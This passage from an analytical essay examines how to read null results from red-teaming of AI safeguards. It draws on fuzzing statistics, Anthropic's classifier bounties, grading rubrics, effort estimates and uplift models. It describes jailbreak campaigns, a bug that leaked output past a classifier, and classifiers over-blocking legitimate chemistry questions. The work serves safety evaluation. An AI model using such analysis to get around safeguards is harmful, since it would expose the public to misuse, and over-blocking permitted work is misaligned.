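The bound is still useful if it is labeled as an upper limit on how often the same pool of attackers, working in the same way on the same system, would find a break. To apply it to other attackers, the developer needs a further reason to think they would be no better at finding breaks than the original pool.

### What software testing has learned about searches that adapt

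Software testers have faced the same problem for decades, and they can study it more closely because they run millions of tests. A fuzzer is a program that automatically generates inputs and feeds them to software to see whether any triggers a bug. Some residual risk remains even after a fuzzing campaign finds no bugs. *Dependency-aware Residual Risk Analysis* (Lee and Böhme, 2025) defines this risk as the probability that the next input would trigger a bug.

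*STADS* (Böhme, 2018) borrows a method from ecology to estimate the risk of something that has never happened. An ecologist who collects insects in a rainforest will not catch every species, but the catch gives some evidence of what is missing. If many species appear in it only once, there are probably many more that the ecologist has not caught, and the next insect has a good chance of belonging to one of them. The Good-Turing estimate of that chance is the number of species caught exactly once divided by the total number of insects caught.

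In Böhme's version, each input is an insect, and its species is the path it takes through the program, together with whether it causes a crash. A first crash would always be a new species, so the chance of seeing any new species is an upper limit on the chance of finding a first crash.

Böhme tried this on libjpeg-turbo, a library for reading images, with a popular fuzzer called AFL. After 12 hours, AFL had run 63.6 million inputs and 447 paths had come up exactly once, which gives an estimated risk of about seven in a million. After 24 hours, it had run 124.8 million inputs and only 95 paths had come up exactly once, so the estimate fell to less than one in a million. AFL had found no crashes at either point, so a report of "no crashes" would not have shown this roughly ninefold difference in estimated risk.

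The time since the last discovery would have been a poor guide to how much remained to be found. At 12 hours, AFL had gone about 18 minutes without finding a new path. At 24 hours, when much less remained, it had gone only 31 seconds.

Böhme notes that the estimates apply only to inputs the fuzzer can generate. A bug that needs another kind of input could exist however low the estimate gets. The same limit applies to a red team that never thinks of a whole class of attacks.

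The estimator also assumes that the fuzzer draws every input from the same distribution, which AFL does not do. AFL is a greybox fuzzer, meaning that it records which parts of the program each input reaches and uses this information to guide the search. *Security Guarantees for Automated Software Testing* (Liyanage, 2021) explains that when an input triggers new behaviour, the fuzzer adds it to the collection of examples from which it makes further inputs. This changes the distribution, and the chance of finding a particular bug goes up as the campaign continues.

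Böhme ran the fuzzer AFL on six programs for a combined 8.2 months and found that the estimators performed reasonably well despite the adaptation. But three years later, *Estimating Residual Risk in Greybox Fuzzing* (Böhme, Liyanage and Wüstholz, 2021) reported that estimators built for fuzzers that do not adapt "systematically and substantially" underestimate the remaining risk when the fuzzer does adapt. An engineer who stops as soon as the estimate looks low enough might have needed a campaign orders of magnitude longer. The paper proposes new estimators to correct for this, and Liyanage reports an analysis in which the bias shrinks as the fuzzer generates more inputs.

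Lee and Böhme have since found an error in the opposite direction when the fuzzer does not adapt, with the Good-Turing estimate of residual risk coming out too high. This happens partly because reaching new code is much more common than finding a bug, and partly because pieces of code come in clusters, so a single run that enters a rarely visited part of a program can reach a thousand new pieces at once. In their example, the Good-Turing estimate jumps to 10.21 after 100 runs, even though a probability cannot exceed 1. Their alternative counts the runs that contain something seen only once, and it gives 0.03. On real programs, a tester who relied on Good-Turing would waste about seven times as much time before stopping as one who used their method.

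The underestimate is probably the more relevant of these errors for red teaming, because people adapt at least as readily as a greybox fuzzer. Treating a red team's failed hours as repeated draws from a fixed distribution is likely to make the system look safer than it is. However, the fuzzing results do not provide a correction factor for human attackers, and it would be a mistake to use "orders of magnitude" as one.

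The ecological idea may transfer to red-teaming better than the numbers do. Organisers could record each distinct strategy that achieves a partial break and count how many appear only once. If the reports in the last week all repeat methods from earlier weeks, the group has probably tried most of the methods it knows. If new kinds of partial break are still appearing at the end, the campaign probably stopped too soon. It is hard to decide when two jailbreaks count as the same strategy. A fuzzer gets an identifier for each path automatically, but a red team would have to make that judgement by hand and publish the rule it used.

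## Which system was attacked and what counted as a break

A null result applies to one target and one success criterion. If the developer changes either, the same attackers might get a different result, even though the published sentence would still be "nobody found a universal jailbreak".

### Describing the target

A guarded chatbot is several programs working together, and a report has to identify all of them:

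- the version of the model that writes the answers, with its settings and any standing instructions
- the version of each classifier, and the thresholds at which it blocks
- the software that connects the classifiers to the model and cuts answers off
- the safeguards that were active during the test, and any that the organisers turned off

The last item can matter a lot. When Sharma and colleagues replayed a sample of the bounty's prompts, the unguarded model gave harmful answers 16% of the time, and refusal training alone lowered that to about 14%. Adding the input classifier reduced it to 2%, and adding the output classifier as well reduced it to 0.5%. "We red-teamed Claude 3.5 Sonnet" could describe a test of any of these systems except the unguarded one.

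A classifier's threshold means little outside that classifier, so it helps to know what share of ordinary traffic the system refuses. Cunningham and colleagues calibrated their older design, which had separate input and output classifiers, to refuse 0.1% of WildChat, a public collection of real chatbot conversations. They report that the input classifier was built on Claude Haiku 3.5 and that the system protected Claude Sonnet 3.7. They also report that the newer design protected a different model, Claude Opus 4, and explain why they think this made little difference.

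Refusal rates also depend on the kind of traffic, so a rate measured on general chat is a poor guide to how strict a classifier is with chemists. The chemical-weapons classifiers that Sharma and colleagues built barely raised refusals on Claude.ai, but they blocked a further 3.4% of chemistry-related conversations from WildChat and wrongly blocked 26% of the chemistry questions in GPQA, a set of very hard science problems.

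### Was the 128-token flaw a break?

In the bounty report that at first seemed universal, a software bug had let through up to 128 more tokens (about a hundred English words) after the output classifier flagged an answer. Sharma and colleagues left the report out, which is reasonable in a paper about classifiers.

The case for counting the report as a break seems stronger if the claim is about a system that people might use. The attacker received enough harmful detail for the report to look like a complete success, and deployed systems have software bugs too. Deciding this after the fact is also a problem, because an organiser who can reclassify a break after seeing it can always keep the count at zero. Sharma and colleagues at least disclosed the report, so readers can judge for themselves.

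A simple test for a break is whether harmful text reached the attacker. By this test, the 128-token flaw counts, but the interface bug in the public challenge doesn't, because it let people advance through the levels without getting anything harmful out of the model. The fairest summary would be that nobody found a universal jailbreak of the classifiers, but one person apparently got past the deployed system because of a software fault. Readers would also want to know when Anthropic repaired the fault and whether the same attack failed afterwards.

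A working output classifier that checks an answer as the model writes it may still let some text out before it stops the answer. Sharma and colleagues tested this on their chemical-weapons system, using about 10,000 answers to machine-generated attacks. They cut off each answer the classifier caught, at the point where a user would have stopped seeing it, and a language model judged 117 of the shortened answers harmful. Graders should therefore score the text the user received, whether or not the classifier later flagged it.

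### How Anthropic graded the answers

To decide whether a bounty answer was detailed enough, Anthropic used rubric grading, which compares an answer with a list of points that a full answer would contain. For each question it worked like this:

1. An unguarded model answered the question five times.
2. A language model picked out the key points in each answer and grouped them by topic. A typical answer had between 8 and 18 topics.
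3. A language model merged the five lists into one rubric, keeping the topics that most of the answers shared.
4. Anthropic scored the five answers against this rubric and took the average. Most unguarded answers covered about two-thirds of the topics.
5. A language model put the attacker's answer into plain English if necessary, and a grader counted the topics it covered. Each topic earned one point, however often it came up.
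6. The answer passed if it scored at least half of the unguarded average, rounded up.

In one example from the paper, the rubric had 12 topics and the unguarded answers averaged 9.2 points, so the pass mark was 5.

This method is quick and consistent, but it counts topics without checking that they form a usable answer. Suppose the library from the first section graded its chatbot this way. A summary that mentioned the train, the knife and the forged will, but named the wrong murderer, might pass. An answer that gave only the murderer's name would fail, even though it spoils the book. Sharma and colleagues print two submissions that passed with 5 and 8 points out of 12, and judge both less useful than the unguarded answer. They acknowledge that the rubrics could produce errors in either direction.

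The amount of help that counts as "half the detail" also depends on the model, because half of a strong model's answer may contain more than all of a weak model's.

### How the verdict depends on the criterion

The bounty's results look very different under different rules:

| Rule | Result in the bounty |
|---|---|
| One report answers all ten questions at half detail | None |
| One report answers more than six questions at half detail | Nine reports |
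| One report answers more than five questions at full detail | None |
| All reports together answer all ten questions at half detail | Yes, with at least four reports succeeding on every question |

The full-detail result is weaker evidence than it may seem. Anthropic paid for answers that reached half the full detail and told participants only whether each answer had met that threshold, so participants had little reason to improve an answer that had already passed.

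Anthropic used different pass marks in other tests. In the automated tests of the chemical-weapons system, an answer needed only a quarter of the unguarded average and at least two topics, but it also had to pass a final check by a language model, which the bounty did not use. According to Anthropic's post, the public challenge relied on Claude's own judgment of whether each answer shared enough detail with an unguarded one. The bounty and the challenge therefore differed in what counted as a break as well as in the system attacked.

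The meaning of "universal" also varies. The bounty required answers to all ten questions, while the paper's general definition requires answers to the "vast majority" of questions in a domain, which Cunningham and colleagues paraphrase as "a majority". If answering a majority of the questions at half detail were enough, the bounty would have produced at least nine universal jailbreaks.

The researchers tested a design in which one classifier reads each answer together with the question. After 100 hours of work, one attack on this design got all eight answers at half detail. Their headline claim for the final production version is that more than 1,700 hours of red teaming produced no attack that got answers to all eight questions in detail comparable to an unguarded model's. That claim would still be true if an attack had got all eight answers at half detail.

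The choice of questions also matters, because only the four bounty reports with an answer to the hardest question could have contained a universal jailbreak. Sharma and colleagues recommend choosing questions that a malicious person would need answered. For safety, they sensibly used questions whose answers were not dangerous. Their result therefore applies to dangerous questions only if the classifiers treat both kinds alike. The challenge's first question asked about protective precautions for handling a nerve agent. Willison pasted it into another chatbot, DeepSeek's R1, which answered it.

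The challenge's progress chart is also hard to interpret because people took the questions in order. The drop from 339 people past the first question to 4 past the eighth may mean that the later questions were harder, or that people gave up.

### When the grader is wrong

The organisers usually catch a wrong pass because they check any claim of a universal jailbreak, but a wrong fail may go unnoticed. In a campaign with no recorded successes, a single wrong fail could have turned a break into a null result.

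Requiring many answers makes this worse. Suppose a grader passes 95% of the answers that deserve to pass, and its mistakes are independent. A strategy that successfully answers all ten questions would then get ten passes only about 60% of the time (0.95^10). Being able to resubmit helps only if the attacker suspects the grader rather than the strategy.

Most of the grader's failures in the public challenge were refusals to grade, especially on the fourth question. Anthropic found that about 1% of the refusals on that question would have become passes if it had regraded them with extra decoding steps and a model without safety training. It also regraded the submissions of the two people who had passed level seven but not level eight, which was the right choice because they were the closest to changing the overall result.

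### Do partial jailbreaks matter?

The last row of the table above lends some support to Willison's objection that partial jailbreaks would also expose worrying gaps. Together, the bounty's participants got half-detailed answers to all ten questions, so someone who combined their methods could have got all those answers without a universal jailbreak. In the challenge, two of the four entrants who passed every level used jailbreaks that Anthropic did not count as universal, but both got detailed answers to all eight questions.

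Anthropic bases its reply on the needs of a novice, who must get reliable and specific answers at many separate steps. A universal jailbreak provides them, and it also works on questions its inventor never tried. With a collection of partial jailbreaks, more may have to be added for each new question.

The illustrative step model of Sharma and colleagues puts numbers on this argument. An attacker facing the prototype gets a fully detailed answer 60% of the time and a half-detailed one otherwise, so the average chance of success at a guarded step is 0.6 × 0.95 + 0.4 × 0.5 = 0.77, compared with 0.95 at an unguarded step. How much this gap matters depends on the number of steps:

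| Steps in the process | Chance of finishing, unguarded | Chance of finishing, guarded | Reduction |
|---|---|---|---|
| 5 | 77% | 27% | 3-fold |
| 10 | 60% | 7% | 8-fold |
| 50 | 8% | 0.0002% | 36,000-fold |

(The paper's reduction of five orders of magnitude for 50 steps is a median over simulated runs, which is somewhat larger than this average.)

The model supports Anthropic's criterion when the process is long and Willison's objection when it is short. An attacker who needs help with only five steps has a better than one-in-four chance of finishing with partial answers.

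The result also depends heavily on the assumption that the attacker never retries a failed step. If the attacker can notice a failure and try the step once more with the same instructions, the guarded chance of success per step rises to about 0.90 and the unguarded chance to 0.9975. Over 50 steps, the reduction then shrinks from 36,000-fold to about 190-fold, which is still a large benefit.

A universal criterion is a good choice for the headline result, as long as the organisers also publish, for each level of detail, how many reports contained answers to one question, two questions, and so on. Readers concerned about a different threat can then apply their own criterion.

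### Graders disagree most on the close cases

Other researchers also have difficulty deciding what counts as success. *What Counts as Attack Success?* (Wan, Alvarado Garcia and colleagues, 2026) reviewed 76 papers on red teaming language models. Of these, 66 reported an attack success rate, the share of attempts that a grader counts as successful. Only five papers developed their own definition of harm, and 23 gave none. Many of the others took a definition from earlier work or left it to the grading model.

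To see how much this matters, the researchers gave the same responses to eight graders. They took 520 harmful requests from a widely used collection and ran two known attacks on two open models, Llama 2 and Llama 3, which produced 2,080 responses. One grader looked for refusal phrases, three were classifiers, and four were versions of GPT-4o with different instructions. One of the researchers also labelled all 1,040 responses to the weaker attack by hand.

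On that attack, the hand labels gave success rates of 4.2% for Llama 2 and 5.0% for Llama 3, while the graders' rates ranged from 1.9% to 7.7%. All eight graders agreed on 928 of the responses, nearly all of them failures. They disagreed on the other 112, which included 39 of the 48 responses that the researcher had labelled as successes. This is a problem for null results, because when a campaign has few successes, graders are likely to disagree on the responses that decide the outcome.

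Graders disagreed partly because they defined harm differently. One might count any answer that complies with the request, while another counts only answers that could plausibly hurt someone. Other disagreements were errors. OpenAI's moderation tool flagged 34 Llama 3 responses that human labelers did not count, and 32 of them appeared to be refusals, mostly of requests about bombs or weapons. That tool rated Llama 3 as significantly more vulnerable than Llama 2, while the classifier from the HarmBench test suite leaned toward rating Llama 2 as more vulnerable.

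The cutoff alone could also change the result. One grader scored responses from 1 to 5. The success rate was 4.6% when scores of 3 and above counted as successes, but 1.3% when only the top score did.

One person did all the hand labelling, and the models are old and small, so the exact figures may not hold for current systems. But the recommendations take little effort to follow. Wan and colleagues ask researchers to state their criterion, check the grader against a small hand-labelled sample, and publish the grader's instructions, model version and cutoff. They also suggest considering more than one grader when a study compares attacks or models.

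### When two success rates can be compared

Besides reporting that nobody broke a new system, developers often claim that it is safer than an old one. Chouldechova, Cooper and colleagues (2026), in *Comparison requires valid measurement*, argue that attack success rates often fail to support such claims. They consider a comparison meaningful when the rates estimate quantities worth comparing and each rate is a valid measurement of its quantity. To meet the first condition, researchers should specify what counts as success, what range of harmful goals they are considering, and what resources and information the attacker has.

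In one published comparison, one attack had a success rate of 89% and its rival 31%. The first attack generated 392 responses to each harmful request and counted as successful if the best one succeeded. The second generated only one response per request. If a request has a 1% chance of working each time, the chance of at least one success in 392 attempts is 1 − 0.99^392, or 98%. Much of the gap could therefore come from the number of attempts.

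Chouldechova and colleagues also gave a small Llama 2 model plain harmful requests, with no jailbreak. They tried each request 50 times at a setting that makes responses vary widely, and 83% of the requests succeeded at least once. The best of 17 jailbreak methods in an earlier study had reached 88% on that model, although the two studies used different graders. A success criterion therefore has to specify whether an attack must work the first time, most of the time, or once in many attempts.

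Grader errors can also make two equally vulnerable systems look different. In their example, attacks on each system truly succeed half the time, and the grader judges 80% of the responses from each correctly. On system A, it counts 76% of real successes and 16% of failures as successes, while on system B it counts 90% and 30%. The expected measured success rates are then 46% for A and 60% for B, so A looks safer only because the grader makes different mistakes on it.

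Chouldechova and colleagues exempt red teaming that only aims to show that a weakness exists from their conditions, and a bare null result involves no comparison either. The conditions do apply to claims of improvement, such as one by Cunningham and colleagues. Red teamers found 13 high-risk vulnerabilities in 695,000 queries against the older design, which uses separate classifiers, and 2 in 226,000 against the newer design, which reads question and answer together. The paper presents this as 2.2 times fewer per query. Using the same pass rule for both systems helps the comparison, but 15 vulnerabilities is a very small sample. If both systems had the same underlying rate and finds were independent, the newer one would get two or fewer of the 15 about a quarter of the time. The newer design may well be better, but these counts are weak evidence of it.

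### What the organisers asked the red team to find

The success criterion also affects the search, since attackers look for what the organisers ask them to find. *On the Framing Effect of AI Red-Teaming Instructions* (Feffer, Qian and colleagues, 2026) reviewed 228 red-teaming exercises and methods, 38 manual and the rest automated. The instructions varied in thirteen ways, including length, how precisely they named a risk, whether they gave examples, and whether they defined harm.

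The researchers then tested some of these differences using language models as attackers. They rewrote each of five sets of instructions from real exercises for three kinds of harm (to people's autonomy, bodies and minds) at three levels of precision, making 45 versions. For each version, the same attacking model produced 100 attacks against each of five target models. Of these 22,500 attacks, 20,812 gave usable results.

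Attacks succeeded 18.3% of the time when the instructions named only a broad kind of harm, 16.1% when they named a narrower category, and 17.3% when they named one specific harm within that category. The most specific instructions worked best for psychological harm but worst for physical harm. On GLM-5.2, the largest target, attacks for physical harm succeeded 13.9% of the time with the broad instruction and 5.3% with the most specific one, possibly because naming a severe harm triggered the model's refusals.

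Instructions with examples of what to look for had a success rate of 21.7%, against 14.4% for those without. Instructions that explicitly defined harm had a lower rate than those that didn't, 15.1% against 18.7%. Other differences between the instructions may explain these results, because the researchers did not vary examples and definitions independently of the five original texts. They also suggest that a formal definition may trigger safety refusals, and a human red teamer would be much less likely to refuse. The results therefore don't justify leaving harm undefined, and organisers can in any case give the grader a precise definition and the attackers a looser one.

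The main findings held up when the researchers repeated the experiment with a frontier model as the attacker and as a target, but they did not test people, so it is unknown how far the numbers apply to a human bounty. Feffer and colleagues write that an exercise "cannot certify the absence of harms it never prescribed", which applies to any campaign. Anthropic asked the bounty's participants for one strategy that worked on ten fixed questions about weapons. Someone who wanted a single answer, or help with a different subject, might have tried quite different strategies.

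## Measuring effort in hours, attempts and time to a break

Engineers measure a machine's reliability against its operating time, so a pump that fails once in 10,000 hours is more reliable than one that fails once in 1,000. Operating time is a much weaker measure of security, because a safeguard that nobody attacks can run for years without a breach. In *Towards Operational Measures of Computer Security* (1993), Bev Littlewood and colleagues proposed attackers' effort as the counterpart of operating time. Security would then be measured by the rate of breaches per unit of effort, or by the chance that a system survives a given amount of effort. They offered the idea tentatively, because effort is much harder to define than time.

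For *A Quantitative Model of the Security Intrusion Process Based on Attacker Behavior* (1997), Erland Jonsson and Tomas Olovsson had students at a Swedish university attack a networked Unix system and record their working time and every breach. From these records they proposed that an attack has three phases. While attackers are still learning, they rarely succeed. Then they try standard methods, and breaches come much faster. Once those methods run out, they have to invent new ones, and breaches become rare again. In the second phase, the times between breaches roughly followed an exponential distribution, as they would if breaches occurred at a constant rate per hour.

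That result gives some support to the constant-rate model behind the 3/*T* bound, but only for the middle phase. Developers have usually already hardened a guarded chatbot against the standard methods, so its attackers probably spend most of their time learning or inventing new attacks. Someone who leaves after three hours may never get beyond learning, and a thousand such people could add 3,000 hours to a campaign's total without seriously testing the system.

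### Attempts and money

Attempts are easier to count than hours, but they vary even more in value. For example, *FAR.AI Launches AI Security Leaderboard Revealing Hundredfold Gap* (2026) reports that testers for the July 2026 leaderboard combined more than 60 publicly documented techniques into 1,000 random attacks and 500 expert-guided attacks on each model. An attack counted as a universal jailbreak if it succeeded on more than three quarters of the harmful requests in a domain.

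On Grok 4.5, the random attacks yielded 63 universal jailbreaks and the expert-guided ones apparently yielded 385. The announcement can be read as giving 385 for both kinds together, but 63 and 385 add up to its overall total of 448. Expert-guided attempts therefore succeeded about twelve times as often as random ones, at about 77 per hundred compared with 6. On Gemini 3.1 Pro, they succeeded about 26 times as often. A report of "1,500 attempts" could therefore describe very different amounts of testing.

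Human work and computing can both be measured in money. FAR.AI estimates that a universal jailbreak cost about $58 to find on Grok and $278 on Gemini. For the two models on which it found none, it reports a cost "above $14,200", which is slightly too strong. If each dollar had the same small chance of success, the rule of three would give a lower bound of only about $4,700 on the average cost per find, which is still 17 times the figure for Gemini. That bound also applies only to this toolkit, since spending another $14,200 on the same 60 techniques might add very little.

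### How Anthropic estimated the bounty's hours

Sharma and colleagues used query logs to estimate how long participants in Anthropic's bounty worked, since nobody had timed them. They divided the programme into time slots of equal length and counted a participant as working for the whole of any slot in which they sent at least one query. They then multiplied the number of these slots by their length to get the total.

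The estimate of hours worked depends heavily on the length of the slots. Suppose a participant sends queries at 10:02, 10:04 and 10:31. She is credited with ten minutes of work if the slots are five minutes long, and an hour if they are half an hour long. To choose a length, the researchers surveyed participants during the programme. They paid $50 per reply and told participants that the payment did not depend on the hours reported. Sixty-nine people replied, and the researchers picked the slot length that brought the logs' total closest to the hours these people reported.

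A different 69 people would have given a different slot length. The researchers measured this uncertainty with a bootstrap, which treats the sample as the whole population. They drew replies at random from the 69, so that some appeared several times and others not at all, and re-estimated the slot length and the total hours. They repeated this 100,000 times and looked at the spread of the estimates.

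They also tested whether that spread was wide enough. In 1,000 trials, they fitted the slot length on 45 of the replies and used it to predict the combined hours of the other 24. To capture the reported total in 90% of trials, they had to widen the interval until it nominally covered 99.9%. The calibrated result is a mean of 4,720 hours, with a 90% interval from 3,242 to 7,417. The headline figure of "3,000 hours" is cautious, since it is below the bottom of that interval.

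However, the interval describes how well the logs predict the hours people reported, which may differ from the hours they worked. Sharma and colleagues warn that relying on self-reports may lead to systematic overestimation, and resampling cannot reveal an error that all the replies share. If everyone overstated their hours by a quarter, the mean would drop to about 3,800 and the interval to roughly 2,600 to 5,900.

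Scripted queries can also fill time slots, which would inflate the estimated hours. The researchers checked for this by excluding queries that arrived more than 1.5 times as fast as the fastest manual rate, and the mean estimate changed by less than 150 hours. Automation therefore probably inflated the bounty's total only slightly.

For their final production system, Cunningham and colleagues report 1,736 hours of red-teaming, estimated from logs in the same way but with five-minute slots. Participants made about 198,000 attempts, or one every 32 seconds. Either scripts sent many of them, or the short slots missed time people spent reading and planning. Hours in this campaign may therefore not be comparable to hours in the 2024 bounty.

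### Who counts as active

The bounty counted 183 active participants, but a person needed only 15 queries and three encounters with the classifiers to qualify. The second condition was a weak way to separate attackers from people who were only trying out the chatbot, because this prototype refused about 44% of ordinary traffic. If each of 15 harmless messages had an independent 44% chance of refusal, the sender would meet the condition about 99% of the time. Some of the 183 may therefore have made little effort to break the system.

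For the later campaigns, Cunningham and colleagues count queries only from users who had more than 5% of their queries refused, to exclude people who may have been using the programme for something other than red teaming. The classifiers in these campaigns refused less than 0.1% of production traffic, so a refusal rate above 5% suggests that a user was red teaming.

Both rules could exclude a careful attacker who rarely triggers a classifier, but that risk seems small because few people attack a classifier for long without triggering it. A minimum number of hours would still be a more informative rule, and organisers could easily publish the headcount at several minimums.

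### Ask for the distribution, not the sum

Spread over 183 active participants, 3,000 hours is about 16 hours each, and the central estimate of 4,720 hours is about 26 each. The four universal jailbreaks that Cunningham and colleagues report against a later, far more permissive system took an average of 27 hours each. The average bounty participant therefore spent less time than it took, on average, to break what was probably an easier system.

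But an average can hide the people who matter most. Here are two ways to reach about 3,000 hours with 183 people:

| | Everyone works equally | A few people do most of the work |
|---|---|---|
| Hours per person | 183 people at 16 hours | 20 people at 100 hours, 163 at 6 hours |
| People who work more than 27 hours | 0 | 20 |
| People who work 100 hours | 0 | 20 |

If a break takes one person 50 hours of accumulated learning, the campaign in the middle column cannot find it, while the one on the right has twenty chances to. A reader who knows only the total hours cannot tell the two campaigns apart. Organisers have already computed each user's hours to get the total, so reporting how many people worked at least 1, 10, 30 and 100 hours would take almost no extra work.

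The times reported by successful attackers can also mislead because they exclude everyone who failed. In the test of the production system, one person found a high-risk vulnerability (detailed answers to more than five of the eight questions) after 30 hours, but the whole group worked 1,736 hours and found only that one. Thirty hours may be a fair estimate of the time needed by someone as able as the finder, while the expected time for someone drawn at random from the group is closer to 1,700 hours. A developer who publishes only one of these figures gives an incomplete account of the effort required.

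Medical researchers have a standard method for data like these. When a patient is still alive at the end of a trial, they don't know the patient's survival time, but their analysis uses the fact that it is at least as long as the trial. Similarly, if an attacker gives up after 12 hours, the time to a break is unknown but longer than 12 hours. Suppose ten people attack a system. Four quit after 5 hours, and one of the other six breaks it in hour 20 while the remaining five are still working. Among those who kept going, one in six succeeded within 20 hours. Reporting the rate as one in ten would be misleading, because it would count the four who quit as if they had tried for 20 hours and failed.

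### When the campaign stops

The result also depends on the rule for ending the campaign. Anthropic announced in advance that its public challenge would run for a week, and a five-day limit would have produced a null result.

Such a report would have been true. If participants spread their 3,700 hours evenly over the week, they had worked about 2,600 by the end of the fifth day, and finding nothing in that time rules out only rates above roughly one find per 900 hours. The actual rate, one universal jailbreak in the full 3,700 hours, is well below that limit. But it would have been a mistake to infer from five days without a find that the sixth would also pass without one.

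Fixing the end date beforehand, as Anthropic did, prevents an organiser from stopping when the results look good. Any null result from an open-ended programme, such as a standing bounty, needs to be reported with a date and the effort up to that date.

A clean run can also be misleading if the developer repairs each break and restarts the count. Suppose a developer promises to release a model after 500 consecutive hours of red teaming without finding a break. Attackers find a break every 500 hours on average, and the repairs don't change that rate. Any 500-hour stretch still has a 37% chance of being clean. On average, the developer will see fewer than two breaks before a clean run begins, and can then truthfully announce that "500 hours of testing found nothing".

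Good repairs would make the clean run more likely, but a reader can only tell whether the repairs helped by seeing the earlier runs. If the time between breaks grew from 50 hours to 100 and then to 300 before the clean run, the system was probably improving.

### Discovery rates for four systems

*Constitutional Classifiers++* (Cunningham et al., January 2026) gives the most detailed effort figures for this family of safeguards. It covers four systems: separate input and output classifiers (the "last generation"), a single classifier that reads the question and answer together (the "exchange classifier"), a two-stage cascade, and a "production-grade" system. The production-grade system also has two stages, but its first stage is a probe, a detector that reads the guarded model's internal activity and needs very little compute.

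The finds in this table are high-risk vulnerabilities. The ranges are exact 95% intervals, calculated here from the published counts assuming that finds are independent.

| System | Finds | Queries | Finds per 100,000 queries | 95% range | Reported discovery time |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Last generation | 13 | 695,000 | 1.87 | 1.0 to 3.2 | 27 hours on average, for the four universal attacks |
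| Exchange classifier | 2 | 226,000 | 0.88 | 0.1 to 3.2 | 100 hours, for the one universal attack |
| Two-stage cascade | 5 | 569,000 | 0.88 | 0.3 to 2.1 | 33 hours on average, for high-risk finds |
| Production-grade | 1 | 198,000 | 0.51 | 0.01 to 2.8 | 30 hours, for the one high-risk find |

The rates fall from top to bottom, but the counts are too small to establish the paper's claim that the production-grade system is the most robust of the four. At the last-generation rate, 198,000 queries would produce 3.7 finds on average, and at most one find about 12% of the time. Allowing for uncertainty in the last-generation rate raises that to about 15%. At the cascade's rate, the same number of queries would produce at most one find about half the time, so there is almost no evidence that the production-grade system is harder to break than the cascade.

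The evidence of improvement is stronger for the three newer systems combined. They had 8 finds in 993,000 queries, against 13 in 695,000 for the previous generation. If all four systems were equally hard to break, the newer three would have 8 or fewer of the 21 finds only about 4% of the time. Classifiers that read the question and answer together are probably an improvement, though the data do not show which version is best.

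Even this calculation counts every find as a separate event, so if one person reported three variants of the same idea, the real sample is smaller. Anthropic also replaced half the questions and changed the rewards for the last two systems, and it gave participants test questions with their grading rubrics. Cunningham and colleagues found that these improved the submissions. Better submissions would tend to raise the newer systems' rates, which makes their lower numbers somewhat more impressive.

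The discovery times are even harder to compare. The top two rows give times for attacks that answered all eight questions, while the bottom two give times for attacks that answered at least six. The number of finds also affects the minimum time, since the fastest of thirteen finds will usually be quicker than a lone find, even if the two systems are equally strong. This complicates Cunningham and colleagues' observation that the production-grade system had the highest minimum discovery time, 30 hours. They acknowledge that such measures depend heavily on the volume of red teaming, which is why they treat the rate per query as their main result.

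Useless queries can lower a rate per query. If one participant had left a script running against the last-generation system and sent 500,000 useless queries, the rate would have dropped from 1.87 to 1.09 without any change in the classifiers. Reporting finds per hour as well would make this distortion visible, because the script would barely change the hours of human work.

### Turning effort into an estimate of risk

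How much red-teaming effort is enough depends on how much effort a real attacker would be willing to make. The UK AI Security Institute's *Making safeguard evaluations actionable* presents this as the missing link between red teaming and release decisions, because a developer needs a measure of how well safeguards work and a threshold on that measure for each level of risk. The institute and several collaborators propose one in *An Example Safety Case for Safeguards Against Misuse*.

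The "safeguard evasion cost" curve tracks how many of a fixed set of harmful requests each red teamer has got the model to fulfil over time. A universal jailbreak appears as a long flat stretch followed by a sudden jump, because once the attacker has it, the remaining requests take little extra work. A collection of partial jailbreaks looks more like a staircase, with new work before each step. The curve therefore gives more information than a verdict of "universal" or "not universal".

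Account bans need separate treatment because a red team that keeps losing its accounts has little time left to look for jailbreaks. In the proposed test, the organisers tell attackers when they would have been banned and add a time penalty to their curves. A second red team estimates the penalty by trying to get new accounts past the identity checks.

An "uplift model" then converts the combined curves into risk. It describes novices who try to cause large-scale harm, and it starts from estimates of the following:

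- how many attempts novices make each year
- how long they are willing to persist before giving up
- how much damage a success does
- how the chance of success grows with time, with no AI assistant and with an unguarded one
- how many requests a novice would make per day

The safeguards enter as a delay. Suppose a novice makes *Q* requests a day, and that evading the safeguards for the first *r* requests takes *E*(*r*) days in all. Then:

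chance of success with the guarded model after *r*/*Q* + *E*(*r*) days = chance of success with the unguarded model after *r*/*Q* days

So the attacker makes the same progress, but later. The expected harm is the number of attempts, times the damage per success, times the average chance of success over all the lengths of time that novices persist. The uplift is the harm expected with the guarded assistant minus the harm expected with none. (The printed formula for the case with no assistant uses the unguarded model's curve, apparently by mistake.)

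In an invented example, a novice can normally make two requests a day, but needs an extra three quarters of a day to get each one past the safeguards. Sixty requests take 30 days without safeguards and 75 with them, because evasion adds 45 days. A novice who gives up after 30 days with safeguards will have completed only 24 requests, which would have taken 12 days without them. Under the model's assumptions, nobody succeeds with less than two weeks of unguarded work, so this novice's chance of success is zero.

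| How long the novice persists | Attempts per year | Chance with no assistant | Chance, unguarded | Chance, guarded |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 30 days | 8 | 0% | 2% | 0% |
| 75 days | 2 | 1% | 10% | 2% |
| Expected successes per year | | 0.02 | 0.36 | 0.04 |

The unguarded assistant adds 0.34 expected successes per year and the guarded one adds 0.02. The safeguards help in this example because most novices run out of patience before getting past them, even though nobody is stopped outright.

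The safety case gives readers a standard for judging null results by defining an attempt as more than two weeks of work, which is at least 80 hours at eight hours a day. Much of that time would go on things other than jailbreaking, but an average of 16 hours per red teamer still leaves a large part of the relevant range unexplored. The safety case's model needs data on what happens when someone keeps trying for weeks, and a campaign in which each person spends only a short time cannot provide this, however many hours it totals.

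A developer can also use the model to simulate what would happen if someone published a universal jailbreak after release. In the paper's simulation, risk takes about three months to rise above the acceptable level, because novices need time to complete their attempts. A developer who can respond within one month would therefore act in time. But the simulation assumes that the news doesn't prompt anyone new to try, which seems optimistic for a widely publicized jailbreak.

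The paper rightly calls this a toy model with highly uncertain parameters. The result is proportional to the number of attempts and sensitive to the patience of the people who make them, and experts have to guess both. The model also suits only slow threats, because most of the delay disappears if a few answers are enough to do serious harm. Still, a developer who uses the model must state how long a determined novice would persist, so readers can check whether the red team worked that long.

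### How long experts need

The AI Security Institute (AISI) has found a universal jailbreak in every system it has tested, so it can report the time to a break instead of hours without one. Its *Frontier AI Trends Report* compares tests of two leading systems, released six months apart in 2024 and 2025, for biological misuse, one of the most heavily defended areas. Expert red teamers needed 10 minutes to find and apply an already public vulnerability in the older system, but they needed more than 7 hours and a new attack to break the newer one.

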